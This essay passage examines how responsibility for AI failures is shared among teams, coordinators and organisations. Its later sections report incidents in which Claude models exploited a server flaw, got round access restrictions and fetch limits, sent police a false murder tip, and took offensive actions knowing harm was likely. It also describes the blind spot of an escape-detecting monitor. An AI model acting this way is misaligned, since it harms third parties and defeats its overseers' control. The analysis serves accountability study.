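Baum and colleagues also separate the provider's duties from those of the organisation that uses the system, as the EU AI Act does. They think a system should stay out of use until people can genuinely oversee it. This could be expensive, but it stops a provider from passing an impossible task to whoever is on duty.

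A coordinator can fill the remaining gap between the teams, though she can't check every combination of parts. The triage fault involved three teams, and twenty teams can form 1,140 different groups of three. She can instead run the whole system on realistic cases. A dozen invented patients, including a child with no records, would test many combinations at once, but somebody from the ward would have to help invent them.

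The role could still become too much for one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed six things a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war, and whether an enemy could take over its software. They doubt that commanders could properly assess all this just because a procedure told them to. A coordinator has an easier task because she doesn't have to make the assessments herself, but she does have to know who made each one, whether they fit together, and whether the people who made them are competent.

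The coordinator also needs real authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing anything, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. Jarmak's rule is to assign responsibility only where control exists. A coordinator who can't delay a launch is likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

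### Dangers that nobody knew about

It seems unfair to blame anyone for a danger nobody knew about, and dangers that arise between parts are often unknown. Jarmak observes that monitoring can record the failures of components while missing failures at the boundaries between them. In the hospital, the model scores adults accurately and the interface does what its designers intended, so no alarm sounds.

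The coordinator who launches without a check shows that a person can be culpable without knowing of the particular danger. But this reply can easily apply to too many cases. In any complex product some combinations remain unchecked, and the people in charge usually know it. If that knowledge were enough for culpability, they would be culpable for nearly every launch.

So responsibility has to depend on how bad the harm could be, how much work a check would take, and whether anyone had reason to expect trouble. In the hospital, trying a dozen invented patients might take half a day, and the fault affects 200 children a year, some of them seriously ill, so skipping that check is hard to excuse. If the fault had appeared only when three rare settings coincided, on one night in ten years, the coordinator would have a good excuse for missing it.

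Some failures become visible only after a system has been running for a while. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose AI agent manages her correspondence. It declines meetings for reasons that are sound in each case, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, it turns away mostly her own students, because they tend to ask at short notice. This pattern isn't visible in any single refusal. Baum and colleagues think we should ask whether her instructions suited her role and whether she reviewed the agent's record often enough for the risks involved, rather than whether she foresaw any particular refusal. She therefore has a duty to keep checking the agent after she starts using it.

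If reasonable checks would have missed a fault, nobody is culpable for it. People may still have to answer for it, and in Kiener's view there may be many of them. When an autonomous lorry kills a pedestrian, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have played a part. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

Having several people who can each answer for part of a failure may not help the victim's family much. Five people could each explain their own part truthfully and still leave the family to work out how the parts fitted together. A coordinator is useful even when nobody is at fault, because she can explain the whole failure.

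### Vouching for research that no author fully grasps

Large scientific collaborations faced a similar problem before AI companies did. *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla, 2014) describes projects in which the work is so widely distributed that it is unclear who can be accountable for the result. A statistician, a laboratory technician and a doctor recruiting patients may each make choices about methods that the others aren't qualified to judge, so no author can vouch for everything in the published paper.

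Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argue that accountability requires a social model of the collaboration, much as interpreting data requires a model of the experiment that produced them. They don't ask one author to master all the specialisms. The social model has to include the participants' interests and values, which may conflict, and how these affect the methods and results. Someone with a good model could say who made which choices and what might have biased them, though they could not vouch for each measurement.

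The decision to fill a blank age with 30 involves a value judgement. Sending every patient without a recorded age to a nurse would take up nurses' time, but assuming that they are all healthy-sized adults risks missing a sick child. An interface engineer may have made this choice without noticing that it was a medical one. The coordinator therefore needs to know who made such judgements and whether they were the right people to make them, as well as who knows which facts.

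A stricter standard may suit smaller projects. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies the tracing condition to research a person does with AI. The test is whether the person understood what the AI produced and endorses it as their own intellectual contribution. This is reasonable for a philosophy paper with one author, but few people, if any, could be authors of a large clinical trial if each had to meet it for the whole trial.

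The same paper recommends relying on the raw session records to describe how the AI was used, because an account written from memory may be more coherent than the process was. This advice could also help large projects. A coordinator who describes a launch from memory may recall the teams checking things together when each team assumed another had done the checking.

A collaboration could document who made each choice and still get a wrong result, so it also needs independent checks on that result.

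### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) tests these distinctions on real events. It describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The models also used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

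Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

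This was much easier to foresee than the triage fault, because nobody had to combine the knowledge of three specialists. Anyone who knew that the model would visit random live pages and was able to fill in forms there could have realised that some of those forms would matter to somebody. If one person approved both the random visits and the ability to fill in forms, that person probably met the technical half of the tracing condition. The published accounts don't identify who wrote or approved the instructions, so we can't tell from them whether any individual was culpable.

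The late discovery resembles the unread log. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. For more than two months, both organisations held a copy of the false tip, and apparently nobody at either knew it was false.

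The police had a much better excuse than Anthropic. They had no reason to expect invented evidence from an AI company's test, and their spam filter had kept the tip away from investigators. Anthropic was running the test, so it had the duty to review what its model had done. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic had found the tip, so the main failure was not looking sooner. The nine days between finding it and telling the police are a separate matter, because someone at Anthropic knew about the tip by then.

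Anthropic has since met some of its other responsibilities. It published an explanation, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but it limits how far the public can check the company's account. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, as Baum and colleagues recommend for a system that people can't yet oversee.

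Better monitoring has to detect the right behavior. After the more serious incidents of the summer, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a human if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The model that wrote to the police was supposed to have internet access, so a monitor that checks only for escapes and unexpected access would probably not have blocked the tip.

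Those summer incidents are closer to the triage case, because the danger arose between two organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the faulty internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, and that all four incidents Anthropic eventually identified came from that partner's tests. A coordinator with access to both organisations could have found the fault by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment, without understanding either organisation's work in detail.

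That check would have kept the models away from real systems, but it would not have shown how they would behave once they reached one. Anthropic later altered the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. A coordinator can bring together only what her colleagues already know, and they could not have known about this tendency unless one of them had tested for it.
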